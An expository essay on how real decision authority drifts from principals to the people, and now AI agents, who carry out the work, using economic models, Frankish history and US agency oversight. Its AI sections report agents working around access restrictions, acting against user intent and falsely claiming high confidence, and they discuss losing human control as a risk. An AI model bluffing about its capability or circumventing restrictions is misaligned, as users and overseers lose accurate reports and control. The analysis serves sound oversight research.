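# How Decision Authority Drifts to Those Who Carry Out the Work

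## Formal authority, real authority and what counts as drift

In most organisations, the people who hold the right to decide depend on others to prepare their decisions and carry them out. Over time, control over the outcome can pass to those who do the work, while the formal right to decide stays where it was. Economists, sociologists and historians have described this in companies, ministries and royal courts, and the question now is whether it also happens when organisations hand work to AI systems.

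In a school, for example, the head teacher has the right to decide the timetable. Her deputy builds it over three weeks in the summer, fitting classes to rooms and part-time staff to their working days, and brings it to her on the Friday before term. She would have liked science in the mornings, but the deputy explains that this would mean undoing the laboratory bookings and asking four part-timers to change their days. Term starts on Monday, so she signs. For practical purposes the deputy chose the timetable, although nobody disobeyed anyone and it may well be a good one.

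The head is the principal, the person or body with the recognised right to decide, on whose behalf others work. The deputy is the executor, whoever carries out the work, whether an official, a contractor, a supplier or an AI system. (Economists usually call this role the "agent", which is confusing now that the word also means a kind of software.) *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The head seems to hold both. In the paper's examples, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve projects that the divisions send up without judging them independently.

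Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on decisions in organisations, observed that authority can run against the organisation chart. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) says that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets a superior's decision guide him without examining its merits. *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946) refers more broadly to a decision "reached by another", which better fits the book's argument that authority also operates upwards and sideways. In Simon's example, an executive accepts his secretary's authority when he leaves a choice of file cabinets to her and takes her recommendation unexamined. The formal hierarchy still matters in Simon's account, but mainly for settling disputes. The chart therefore shows whose decision would prevail in an open disagreement, though that person might still be unable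 to get it carried out.

When there is no open dispute, much depends on the executor's discretion, the range of choices he can make without breaking his instructions or being overruled. The superior is limited in turn by what Simon called the "zone of acceptance", the range of orders a subordinate will follow. Authority also varies by subject. As Simon pointed out in 1946, a line officer who follows the accounting department's rules on requisitions is under its authority for requisitions, and perhaps for nothing else. The head may have lost control of the timetable but kept firm control of hiring, so it makes little sense to ask in general whether she is "really in charge".

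The German sociologist Max Weber (1919) observed in *Politics as a Vocation* that no official in the modern state owns the money he pays out or the buildings and weapons he controls. A medieval vassal, by contrast, paid for the administration of his district himself and brought his own equipment to war. Modern officials can still have power of their own because of their expertise. In *Bureaucracy*, Weber compared the political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert, whether that master is a parliament, an elected president or an absolute king. According to Weber, Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but they failed because his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

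Some of Weber's other observations support the opposite view. An occupying army need only change the top officials, and the bureaucracy will keep running for the occupier. Bismarck spent years making his ministers dependent on him, but when he resigned, he was surprised to see them carry on undismayed. A monarch can easily replace an awkward official, since others are waiting for promotion. Weber also did not think that being indispensable gives anyone power, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies. In his view, the governed cannot replace the apparatus as a whole, because it rests on training and habits that nobody can improvise. A principal may thus be able to dismiss any single executor but unable to replace them all, so anyone who claims that real authority has moved needs to say whether it moved to individual executors or to the group.

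That last question is harder to answer with AI agents, software systems that carry out open-ended tasks by choosing their own steps and using tools such as databases or email. Suppose the school buys some to do the deputy's three weeks of work. An AI agent layer, made up of the agents and the software that coordinates them, now sits between the head's instruction and the finished timetable. Like Weber's official, an AI agent owns none of the machinery, but it also has no office or title. Dong (2026), in *When Execution Is No Longer Human*, argues that power then lies with whoever writes the agents' standing instructions, grants them tools, decides what they retain in memory and sets the point at which a human must step in. Dong imagines a research agent shared by several departments of a drug company. The scientists want novelty, finance wants weak projects stopped early, the compliance staff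 want stronger evidence, and the agent's settings determine whose preference prevails. The paper is an essay with a hypothetical case, and it assumes that current agents have no goals of their own, but its warning is useful. A head who loses control of the timetable to the AI agent layer may have lost it to the agents, the software company or the colleague who configured the system.

### A test for drift

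Authority drift is a shift of real authority from principal to executor that the principal did not choose, while formal authority stays where it was. The test is whether the principal could have obtained a different outcome on a particular decision had she wanted one, and how much time, effort and conflict it would have taken. Authority has drifted if getting a different outcome becomes slower or harder over time. If a head teacher could have moved science to the mornings in half a day five years ago, but would now need two weeks and an argument with the staff, real authority over the timetable has drifted away from the head, even if every timetable in between was excellent.

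The effort needed to get a different outcome has to include the effort of finding out what else was possible. Aghion and Tirole's principal can always reverse her subordinate, but she holds back because she knows too little to be sure of choosing better. Although she has lost nothing on a narrow reading, she can get a different outcome only by learning enough to choose it, which may take a lot of work.

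The phrase "did not choose" in the definition is hard to apply. The head signed the timetable every year, and each signature was a choice. Simon thought the most important effect of an executive's decisions, and refusals to decide, was cumulative, and he compared it to erosion by trickling water. Each contract an executive handles helps to settle how people will handle the next one, whether it will reach the executive at all, and how much preparation subordinates will have done by then. A principal can choose every step in such a series without choosing where it ends up, and this should count as drift because otherwise hardly anything would.

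Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly. Most of the time the principal does not want another outcome, or does not know that there is one to want. But the parts of the question correspond to four things that an outsider can look for:

1. How often the principal overrules proposals. If she sometimes wants something different and can get it, some proposals should come back changed.
2. What a reversal costs in money, delay and other work that people must redo.
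3. How long it would take to replace the executor. Reversals normally need his cooperation, and if he withholds it the principal can move only as fast as she can find somebody else.
4. Whether the principal can name an alternative. A head who cannot describe a second workable timetable is in no position to ask for one.

The overruling rate is the easiest of these measures to count but also the easiest to misread. A head who has accepted forty proposals in a row may have lost control, or she may have a deputy who knows what she wants and proposes only what she would accept, in which case she still controls the timetable. Congruence is the term for how far the executor's preferred choice also serves the principal. The head can't tell the two kinds of deputy apart until she asks for something the deputy doesn't want. How hard it is to reverse a decision and how long it would take to replace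 the deputy therefore probably deserve more weight than a run of approvals, and the most direct check is for the head to insist, once, on a change that the deputy dislikes. Frederick's serfdom decrees were something like this check, but their failure shows only that he lacked control at that moment, and if he had never had it, no authority had drifted.

There is also no natural threshold for drift, because a two-week delay that matters little in a pension reform can be fatal in an evacuation. The signs are better for comparing a principal with herself five years earlier than for sorting organisations by whether they have drifted.

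### Delegation, shirking, corruption and seizure

Deliberate delegation is not drift, though it can look exactly like it from outside. If the head tells her deputy that he can settle the timetable, and she can reverse this with a memo, she has chosen to give him real authority. Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" for something stronger, in which the subordinate also receives the formal right and the principal can no longer overrule him. That is not drift either. But drift can still follow delegation. If the head finds some years later that she could not take the timetable back if she tried, authority has shifted further than she agreed to.

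An executor shirks by doing less work than the job requires. The deputy who reuses last year's timetable to save himself trouble is shirking, but the head will get a proper one if she notices and demands it. Corruption is a breach of duty for private gain, as when the deputy takes money from a teacher who wants her Fridays free. Both can flourish where drift has already happened, because nobody is in a position to check. Drift is harder to correct because it requires no breach of duty or bad motive, so an investigation of an honest, hard-working deputy would find nothing to punish.

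Open seizure differs from drift because it challenges the formal right to decide. If a deputy announces that he no longer needs the head's signature, everyone can see the dispute and the governors can take sides. The officials who quietly let King Frederick's decrees on serfdom lapse are closer to the line between the two. They disobeyed him, but they never claimed the right to decide the matter, and he kept all his formal powers.

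### The mayors of the palace

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, for more than 250 years. By the eighth century, on the traditional account, its kings held the throne but their chief official, the mayor of the palace, governed. Einhard's *The Life of Charlemagne* describes a king who had his title, his flowing hair and his long beard, and who sat on the throne and gave ambassadors answers that others had suggested to him or even imposed on him. He owned a single estate, lived otherwise on whatever the mayor chose to allow him, and travelled by ox-cart. The mayor ran everything at home and abroad, and his office had become almost hereditary. Then the mayor Pippin took the crown, and the last Merovingian king, Childeric III, went into a monastery.

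If Einhard is right, the case only just passes the test, because the king could not choose his own answers to ambassadors and had little means of replacing the mayor. Formal authority stayed with the Merovingians until Pippin openly seized it in a coup, which ended the drift by reuniting title and control.

But Einhard belonged to the winning side. Pippin was Charlemagne's father, and Einhard acknowledged in his preface that Charlemagne had cared for him since childhood. He probably wrote around 817, and he credited Pope Stephen with ordering Childeric's removal, whereas the Royal Frankish Annals name Stephen's predecessor Zacharias. The annals are little better as evidence. Costambeys, Innes and MacLean (2014), in *The creation of Carolingian kingship to 800*, think that every Frankish source for the takeover except charters most likely dates from after 768, when Pippin's sons had inherited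 and needed their father's accession to look proper. The surviving papal sources don't cover the takeover. The biography of Zacharias breaks off in 749, and the collected letters between the popes and Pippin's family have a gap from 747 to 753. McKitterick (2000), in *The Illusion of Royal Power in the Carolingian Annals*, doubts that the pope had any part in the events of 751, and recalls that the Huguenot lawyer Hotman suspected Pippin's family of having hired "men of ingenuity" to exaggerate the idleness of the old kings.

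Historians still disagree about how idle those kings were. Theo Kölzer, who edited the Merovingian royal charters, argued in Becher and Jarnut's collection *Der Dynastiewechsel von 751* that the late kings were as powerless as tradition holds. A reviewer of the collection was unconvinced in 2007, and pointed to the court judgments of Childebert III, who reigned around 700, as signs that the royal office still functioned. If the reviewer is right, the shift came later and faster than Einhard's account of a long decay suggests.

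Some of the story does not depend on Einhard. In a charter of 20 June 751 Pippin is still mayor of the palace, and by 1 March 752 he is king of the Franks. More tellingly, Pippin and his brother Carloman, the joint mayors, had put Childeric on the throne, in 743 by McKitterick's dating, after a period with no king. An executor who can do without a principal and then select one has real authority on any definition. Their reason for choosing a king is less clear. An older history, *Pippin King of the Franks*, suggests that they wanted a better claim to the obedience of Aquitaine and Bavaria, which would mean that the king's formal authority survived partly because it was useful to the mayors who had taken over the real authority.

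The mayors are good evidence that one person can hold the title while another has all the control, but they don't show reliably how that happened or whether any king consented along the way. The same problem can arise in more ordinary settings, because the people who carry out the work usually keep the records. For example, a count of overruled proposals may be unreliable if it comes from a log that the deputy maintains.

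Drift has entered discussions of catastrophic risk because of what might happen if AI agents began carrying out most of the important work in governments and companies at the same time. Ministers, directors and voters could keep their formal authority but lose the power to change course. A bad decision does limited harm while somebody can still reverse it. Once nobody can, later mistakes stand too, and there may be no outside party left to step in, as a school's governors could. Whether control would actually pass to AI agents is a separate question. The Frankish case cannot settle it, because the mayors had armies and a family with designs on the throne, which a timetabling system does not have.

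## How better information gives the executor control

An executor may gain real authority just by knowing more about the options than the principal does, so that she is better off accepting his proposal than acting on what little she knows. Aghion and Tirole built a mathematical model of this, and other economists have since added an AI system to it. The original model is simple enough to work through in full, with the head teacher as principal and her deputy as executor.

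### The model

The deputy looks into several possible projects, here timetables, which at first all look alike. Each would give the head some profit and the deputy some private benefit. His private benefit is what he personally gains from the choice, such as perks, experience or a chance to show his ability, less the trouble of carrying it out. The head's favourite timetable is worth B to her, and the deputy's favourite is worth b to him. If they do nothing, both get zero. For each of them, at least one timetable is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

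Two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, describe congruence. If the deputy gets his favourite timetable, the head can expect αB, so when α is 0.6 she gets on average 60% of what her own favourite would give her. If the head gets her favourite, the deputy can expect βb. In the simplest version, only two timetables are worth considering, and α and β both equal the chance that the head and deputy want the same one.

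Effort buys a chance of finding out. The head learns what every timetable is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The deputy learns the same with probability e. Each chooses how hard to look, and each further increase in the probability costs more than the last. An informed head picks her own favourite, whatever the deputy proposes. If she is uninformed and he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither has found out anything, he admits it and nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

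EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. The first term covers the cases in which she decides and the second those in which he does. His chance of deciding, (1 − E)e, measures his real authority, although she could have refused every time.

Rubber-stamping means approving a proposal without forming an independent judgement of it. In this model, it is the sensible choice for an uninformed head. If she picks a timetable blindly, she expects it to go badly. If she refuses the proposal, she gets zero, and if she approves it, she expects αB. Approval is therefore her best option whenever α is above zero, even if the deputy's choice gives her only a tenth of what the best timetable would.

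This depends on the deputy never wanting something that would leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole deal with the exception in a footnote. If one of the timetables under serious consideration would cause her a loss, and the deputy can prove what a timetable is worth, she can withhold her signature until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. The exception probably deserves more than a footnote, because a principal who knows nothing about the options still has some power as long as she can demand evidence and check it.

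How hard each of them looks follows from two conditions, in which h(e) is the cost of the deputy's effort and the dash marks the cost of a little more:

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

(1 − E)b = h′(e)

The left-hand sides give the benefit of being slightly more likely to know. If the head did no research, she would still expect eαB from the deputy's proposals, so knowing gains her only the difference between that and B. She researches harder when more is at stake, when his preferences are further from hers, or when he is likely to find nothing. The deputy benefits from knowing only if she doesn't know, since otherwise she would overrule him. He therefore works harder the less she interferes.

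Ordinary supervision has the opposite effect. More auditing makes people more honest because they already know that false expense claims are wrong. But when the best timetable isn't known in advance, a head who researches timetables herself makes it more likely that the deputy's work will be wasted.

### What overload does

Suppose B and b are both 1, α is 0.6, and effort reduces the deputy's payoff by e²/2 and the head's by kE²/2. A higher k means the head finds it harder to make time. The deputy's condition becomes e = 1 − E, and substituting this into the head's condition gives E = (1 − α)/(k − α). Raising k from 2 to 4 represents overload.

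| Congruence α | Head's cost k | Head informed, E | Deputy informed, e | Deputy decides, (1 − E)e | Head's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The last two columns match by coincidence when k is 2. Quadratic costs are a simplification. Aghion and Tirole assume that the cost of a little more effort rises without limit as a person approaches certainty, which rules out perfect knowledge. Quadratic costs don't rule it out, but both probabilities stay below 1 here.

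At a congruence of 0.6, overload raises the deputy's chance of deciding from 0.51 to 0.78, and the head is better off because the deputy works harder. The chance that neither of them finds a usable timetable falls from about 20% to 10%, which helps her more than getting his favourite more often hurts her. If his effort had stayed at 0.71, her payoff would have dropped to 0.47 instead of rising to 0.56.

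At a congruence of 0.2, the same overload cuts the principal's payoff from 0.31 to 0.25. The executor still works harder, but what he finds is worth little to her. With these costs, the two effects cancel out at an α of about 0.41. That figure applies only to this example, but more generally the principal should worry about drift when congruence is low and may gain from it when congruence is high.

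Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation is always overloaded, meaning that one more subordinate would cost more than he brought in if everybody's effort stayed the same. The head might do better to promise to stay away, but her deputy wouldn't believe her, since she would have every reason to come back and check. If she has too many subordinates, her promise to leave them alone is credible because she can't check their work. A head who takes on too much for this reason has chosen to lose some control, so her case is closer to delegation than to drift. Aghion and Tirole also describe a head who simply has too much to do and endorses many bad projects against her will.

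Overload may also make the deputy less forthcoming. Suppose he could tell the head something that would make her research easier. He can expect βb if she becomes informed and eb from getting his own way if she stays uninformed, so he gains by helping her only if β is greater than e. In the example, overload raises e from 0.71 to 0.88, so a deputy who used to explain things might now prefer not to. He can keep her dependent on him just by leaving her to work it out for herself, without lying or hiding anything.

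All of this assumes that the principal's effort discourages the executor's. Orzach and Quist (2024) question that assumption in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration*, using Apple in the early 2000s as an example. Steve Jobs talked to the design chief every day, and once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Apple's designers often said that this motivated them. In Orzach and Quist's model, the employee comes up with an idea and the manager investigates how good it is, so her work can save him from carrying out an idea that would have hurt them both. If their interests are close enough and the extra information is valuable enough, he works harder when she is more involved. A busy head could then lose control of the timetable and also get a worse-prepared one. Which model fits better depends on the work, and the field experiments on officials'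 autonomy in the next section address that question more directly than theory can.

### Hurry, shared control and other causes

Aghion and Tirole also give urgency as a cause of the executor's control, as when the deputy brought the timetable to the head on the Friday before term. In this part of their model, the principal can start checking only once she has a proposal. She loses a week of the proposal's returns for each week she spends checking, but she might find a better project. That project is worth less when there is little time left to use it, so she checks only briefly when the deadline is short. If congruence is high enough, she doesn't check at all. Company directors and outside members of a thesis jury are often in this position if they get involved only when the document is finished.

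An executor whose proposal doesn't suit the principal might deliver it late, so that she has less time to overrule him. An executor whose proposal does suit her has no reason to delay, so she might become suspicious of late proposals and examine them more closely. Aghion and Tirole mention this possibility without working it out.

Adding superiors can help or hurt the executor. If several partners share the profit equally, each has less reason to check his work and may leave it to the others. But more people are also checking, and if the task gets much harder for one person past a certain point, dividing it can improve oversight. When the superiors want different things, the executor may be able to play them off against each other. But one of them may also veto his plan, or each may do her own research because she doesn't trust the others.

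Better performance measurement also increases the executor's real authority. If the head can see how well a timetable worked and pay the deputy accordingly, the deputy works harder and the head has less reason to check his work. General Electric in the 1980s fits this pattern, according to an account Aghion and Tirole cite. The corporate office gave little attention to the managers of its long-established businesses and controlled them through budgets and bonuses, but it was closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure.

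A principal who defers to protect her reputation knows of a better option but chooses to hold back, and she can reverse that choice. For example, a head who will work with many deputies may decide to overrule them only when a proposal would do real harm, because deputies who expect her to interfere over small things stop trying.

The paper's abstract lists lenient rules as another cause, but Aghion and Tirole never model them separately. They only suggest, in a footnote, that rules restricting what subordinates can do might raise congruence. If so, relaxing the rules would let the executor propose things that suit him but not his superior.

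### When the principal can still step in, at a price

Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, an arrangement between keeping the right to decide and giving it away. The executor goes ahead without prior approval, and the principal can stop him afterwards only at a high cost. They compare such an intervention to impeaching a president or removing a company's management through a takeover.

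In their version, the principal's best project is sometimes worth a lot and sometimes only a little, and the loss from a reversal lies between the two. Suppose the deputy publishes the timetable himself and the head can withdraw it, but doing so would make two weeks' work for the staff. She will withdraw it for the equivalent of a month's better teaching, but not for a few days' worth. The deputy therefore has more freedom than if he needed her signature but less than if she could never overrule him, and his effort also falls between those two cases.

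Aghion and Tirole treat the effort needed to reverse a decision as fixed. It can rise, however, and contingent delegation can then turn into drift without anybody changing a rule. If buses, exams and part-time contracts all come to depend on the published timetable, withdrawing it might take six weeks' work. The head would still have the right to withdraw it, but would no longer do so even for a gain worth a month of work. An AI agent that acts first and leaves a log for later review works under the same arrangement, so the reviewer's control depends largely on how much work it would take to undo the agent's actions.

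### Putting an AI into the model

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an AI does the principal's research. E is now the AI's capability, the probability that it finds out what every project is worth. The AI needs no effort, everyone knows its capability, and once informed it picks the principal's favourite project. The executor is still human and still chooses e.

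The human's effort satisfies (1 − E)b = h′(e), as before, if the AI has the last word, and (1 − Eβ)b = h′(e) if he does. He works harder when he has the last word, because the AI can't overrule him and waste his research. Under both arrangements, his effort falls as the AI gets better. Athey and colleagues call this falling "asleep at the wheel". *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, an experimental study, found something similar when people saw confident AI predictions.

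A better AI can therefore leave the organisation worse off. With the same quadratic cost for the human, B and b equal to 1, and the AI having the last word, the principal's payoff is E + α(1 − E)². If the human is very well aligned with her, with an α of 0.9, she gets 0.9 without an AI but only 0.725 with one that finds the answer half the time, because the human now does half as much work. The better aligned the human is, the more often the AI has to succeed before it is worth having, from a third of the time with an α of 0.6 to about 89% of the time with an α of 0.9.

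A perfect AI, which Athey and colleagues call "replacement AI", would always be worth using. Short of that, the principal may prefer an AI less reliable than the best she could have ("unreliable AI"), so that people keep paying attention. If people make the final decision and their effort barely changes in response to the AI, she wants it to be as good as possible ("augmentation AI"). If their effort changes a lot, she may even want an AI whose choices they dislike ("antagonistic AI"). Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, illustrates the last type with managers who like to hire people who look like them. An unbiased AI would annoy these managers enough that they would read every application to argue for their own candidates. Athey told Miller that this wouldn't help an owner who wanted to get rid of the bias.

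Paying people more to stay alert has limits too. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, studied workers who check an AI's output and earn money for correct answers. When the AI is nearly always right, a worker can earn almost all the money by passing on its answers unchecked. With a fixed payment per correct answer, the amount needed to keep workers checking grows at least in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. Cutting errors from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 therefore makes the minimum payment ten times higher. More elaborate accuracy bonuses can slow this growth but not stop it. The paper proposes planting some wrong answers and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for checking doesn't depend on how often the AI itself is wrong.

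### Which assumptions AI agents strain

In Athey and colleagues' model, a better AI reduces the executor's real authority. The human executor decides with probability (1 − E)e, and both 1 − E and e fall as E rises, so control moves back to the principal. This happens only because an informed AI chooses exactly what the principal would have chosen. An AI that chooses differently is in effect another executor, with its own α.

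Athey and colleagues acknowledged that giving an AI the right objective is difficult. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to writing a contract. Neither a contract nor a reward specified by developers can cover every situation, so with AI agents "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Some of the mismatch arises because principals can't fully put their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) cites evidence that some people are much worse at this than others, and that this affects the results they get when an AI decides for them.

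Shopping is a fairly harmless example. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested AI agents that chose products for a buyer, and found that a product's position on the page had a large effect that varied by model. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports from the same test that Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, picked from the top half of the listings 77% of the time. Buyers don't usually care where on the page a product appears. Those models are old by now, but newer ones also depart from what their users want. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website, with minimal real-world impact. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluator METR, lists 44 cases in which AI agents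 clearly acted against the user's intention. These lists show that congruence is imperfect, but α can't be estimated from them because they leave out the tasks that went well.

Aghion and Tirole also assume that an executor who has found nothing will admit it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tested this with a language model that earned a fee for each task a user gave it, even if it failed. They told the model its true chance of success each time, and it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, such reports destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss remains even if the user knows the model bluffs, because its reports still lack the information she needs. The fee gave the model a reason to bluff, so the experiment doesn't show how often AI agents bluff without such an incentive.

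Bluffing can remove the head's reason to rubber-stamp the deputy's proposals. Suppose that the deputy in the first row of the table always proposes something, even when he is guessing. If the head can't tell his guesses from his informed proposals, she gains from approving them only if the average loss from a blind guess is less than 1.5 times her gain from the best timetable. In high-stakes work, a bad guess can easily do more harm than that.

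Arghal and colleagues also drop the assumption that everyone knows how capable the AI is. Their user starts out unsure of its ability and honesty, and she learns how it performs only by giving it work. This makes it hard to decide in advance how much to delegate.

An AI agent may not dislike work, but its effort still costs somebody money in computing. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) models an operator who chooses which language model to use and how much text it can generate while working on the problem. The customer sees only the quality of the result, so an operator who gets too small a share of the value may use the cheaper, weaker model. This hidden effort needn't increase with freedom as the deputy's does. An operator paid by the amount of text has no reason to use a better model just because the customer has stopped checking.

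Suppose the AI agent replaces the deputy. It always finds out what every timetable is worth, so e is 1, but its choices suit the head less well, with an α of 0.5 instead of 0.6. With k at 2, her payoff is about 0.56, compared with 0.51 from the deputy. The AI agent decides 75% of the time, up from 51% for the deputy. She is right to switch, even though she ends up with less control and an executor whose preferences are further from her own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a compatible result using a different approach. Handing over every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment, but handing over particular kinds can be rational with only moderate alignment if the AI has a large enough advantage in knowledge or ability.

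The head would still sign every timetable. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction in the same way, and concludes that a system which proposes the options can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. Overload would also no longer benefit the head. If k rises to 4, the AI agent decides about 88% of the time and the head's payoff falls from 0.56 to 0.53. The deputy made up for the head's absence by working harder, but an AI agent that already knows what every timetable is worth has nothing more to learn from extra effort.

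## Discretion inside a bureaucracy

An executor can also gain control through gaps in the instruction. No rule covers every case, so whoever handles a case has to decide what the rule left open. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials in the early decades of the Dutch student grant system had to judge whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough to deserve a scholarship. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and they gave girls less than boys because a girl could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anybody who could afford a car could afford to pay for his own education.

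*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) attributes the sewing rule to the office's informal culture, but for a young woman who applied, it was still government policy. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky called such officials "street-level bureaucrats", meaning public employees, such as welfare workers, tax inspectors and police officers, who deal directly with citizens and have a lot of discretion over benefits and penalties. In a 1980 book, he argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

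Better drafting would close only some of these gaps. However precise the tax code is, a tax office never has enough staff to check every return in full, so somebody has to choose which ones to check. That choice determines who can get away with a doubtful deduction.

The Dutch education ministry regarded a grant as a favour and was content to let its officials decide who got one, so their discretion was not yet drift. Superiors also had to sign the decisions, and legislators and courts later added objection procedures, principles of sound administration and a right of appeal that applicants could use without a lawyer. But courts review whether a decision was lawful, and officials can shape policy a good deal through lawful decisions. Whether authority has drifted depends on how hard it would be for the minister to get a different result, which depends partly on whether the minister can act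 alone.

### When the principal has to agree with itself

The head teacher can change the timetable without anyone's consent, but a legislature can correct an agency only if enough of its members want the same correction. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) models how an agency can use this difference. The agency can do this even if legislators see everything it does, so it doesn't need the hidden knowledge that gave the deputy his control.

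Suppose policy on air pollution runs along a line from 0, very lax, to 10, very strict. One chamber wants 3 and the other wants 6, and each prefers whatever is closer to its own favourite. Policy starts at 1. The first chamber would accept anything up to 5, which is as far from 3 as 1 is, and the second would accept much stricter policies. They bargain and pass a statute that sets policy at 4.

The agency that carries out the statute would like an 8. If it moves to 6, the first chamber will want to go back to 4, but the second wants exactly 6 and will block any bill that changes it. The agency can stay at 6 for as long as both chambers keep their preferences.

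If the agency goes all the way to 8, it does worse, because both chambers now want a lower number and will pass a correction. The second chamber's favourite is 6, so it likes 4 no better than 8 and will insist on something higher than 4. The new statute will fall between 4 and 6, perhaps at 5. An agency that understands this stops at 6. The original bargain is probably lost either way, because the deal the chambers can reach depends on where policy stands when they start to negotiate.

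The agency's freedom therefore depends on how far apart its principals are. It would have to deliver a 4 if both chambers wanted a 4, but it could go to 7 if a president with a veto wanted a 7. McCubbins and colleagues draw the full American version in two dimensions: how strict the policy is and how much it favours established factories. The House, the Senate and the president form the corners of a triangle, and legislation cannot correct the agency while it stays inside.

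McCubbins and colleagues' main case is air pollution law, although there the courts moved the policy. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, judges read it as requiring regulators to keep clean air from getting significantly worse. They conclude that the enacting coalition had not expected this change and that Congress could not substantially undo it, because too many of those who could block a reversal liked the result. Congress could still change procedure, and in 1977 it required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record and explain its decisions more clearly.

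Their general remedy is procedure. An agency that must announce a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing cannot surprise politicians with a finished policy, and the old coalition has time to act while its own policy is still in force. The evidence for this is mixed. Woods analysed a survey of US state administrators and found that where agencies had to carry out regulatory analyses, administrators thought elected politicians had less influence over the rules. The association was strongest for cost–benefit tests. The survey measured only perceived influence, but the theory predicts that such requirements would increase politicians' influence.

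The model also ends after the agency moves once, whereas a real agency has to ask for next year's budget. It leaves out the president's power to dismiss the head of an agency or issue an executive order without asking either chamber. These powers probably give agencies less room to move away from the president than from Congress. McCubbins and colleagues say in a footnote that the model describes the problem politicians have to solve, not how agencies normally behave.

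### Whether legislatures have lost control

Scholars already disagreed about how agencies normally behave. The economist William Niskanen proposed the best-known theory of agencies that escape control in 1971. In his theory, an agency wants the largest budget it can get and knows what its services cost, while the legislature doesn't. The agency therefore asks for the most that the legislature would pay rather than go without the services, and government ends up too large. The political scientist James Q. Wilson similarly concluded that American regulators "operate with substantial autonomy" because neither Congress nor the White House watches them closely.

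People who held this view could cite plenty of evidence. Congress seldom held oversight hearings and usually gave appointments and budgets only a cursory look, and its members often knew little about what the agencies did.

In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran replied that all of this would also be true if Congress were firmly in charge. Congressional committees can reward an agency through its budget, influence who gets appointed long before the confirmation hearing, and keep in touch informally through their staff. Public hearings take a lot of resources, so a committee saves them for agencies that stray from what it wants. If the threat of a hearing keeps agencies in line, the committee rarely has to hold one. Counting hearings therefore doesn't show who is in charge, just as counting the head teacher's approvals didn't.

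The two theories make different predictions about what happens when the legislature changes its mind. An agency outside the legislature's control will carry on as before, while one under its control will change course too, preferably before a hearing is called. Weingast and Moran tested this on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and which many people in the late 1970s considered the worst example of an agency out of control. It had sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and opticians, and tried to restrict television advertising to children.

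Weingast and Moran measured what senators on the FTC's oversight subcommittee wanted using the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby group, gives to members of Congress. These scores alone correctly predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. At times between 1964 and 1976 when the subcommittee's scores were higher, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under the new Truth-in-Lending Act and a smaller share under older laws on fur and wool labelling and on the protection of small businesses. The FTC's activism had support in the Senate, and Michael Pertschuk, its chairman from 1977, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee.

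After the 1976 election, only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Its average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. In September 1979 senators held hostile hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted the rules on children's advertising and the most controversial investigations. Weingast and Moran interpret this as a new committee reversing the old one's policy.

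Their statistics are weaker than this account suggests. The subcommittee and the FTC may both have been responding to the same consumer movement, in which case the caseload would have followed the scores even if the subcommittee had no control over the agency. The longer journal version of the study also drew criticism, to which Weingast and Moran (1986) replied in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice*. A separate study by Faith, Leavens and Tollison, cited in *Bureaucratic Structure and Congressional Control*, offers some support, since it also found that committee membership affected agency policy.

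The years after 1976 are more informative because Congress clearly wanted the agency to change course. The agency did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was beyond control. But the change took two to four years and required public hearings and sanctions, so Congress's invisible influence had not been enough. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to cases already under way and perhaps to a stubborn chairman, both ordinary reasons why it takes time to reverse the decisions of those who carry out the work. A cleaner test would follow many agencies after committee members died or retired for reasons unrelated to policy, and measure how soon each agency changed course without a hearing.

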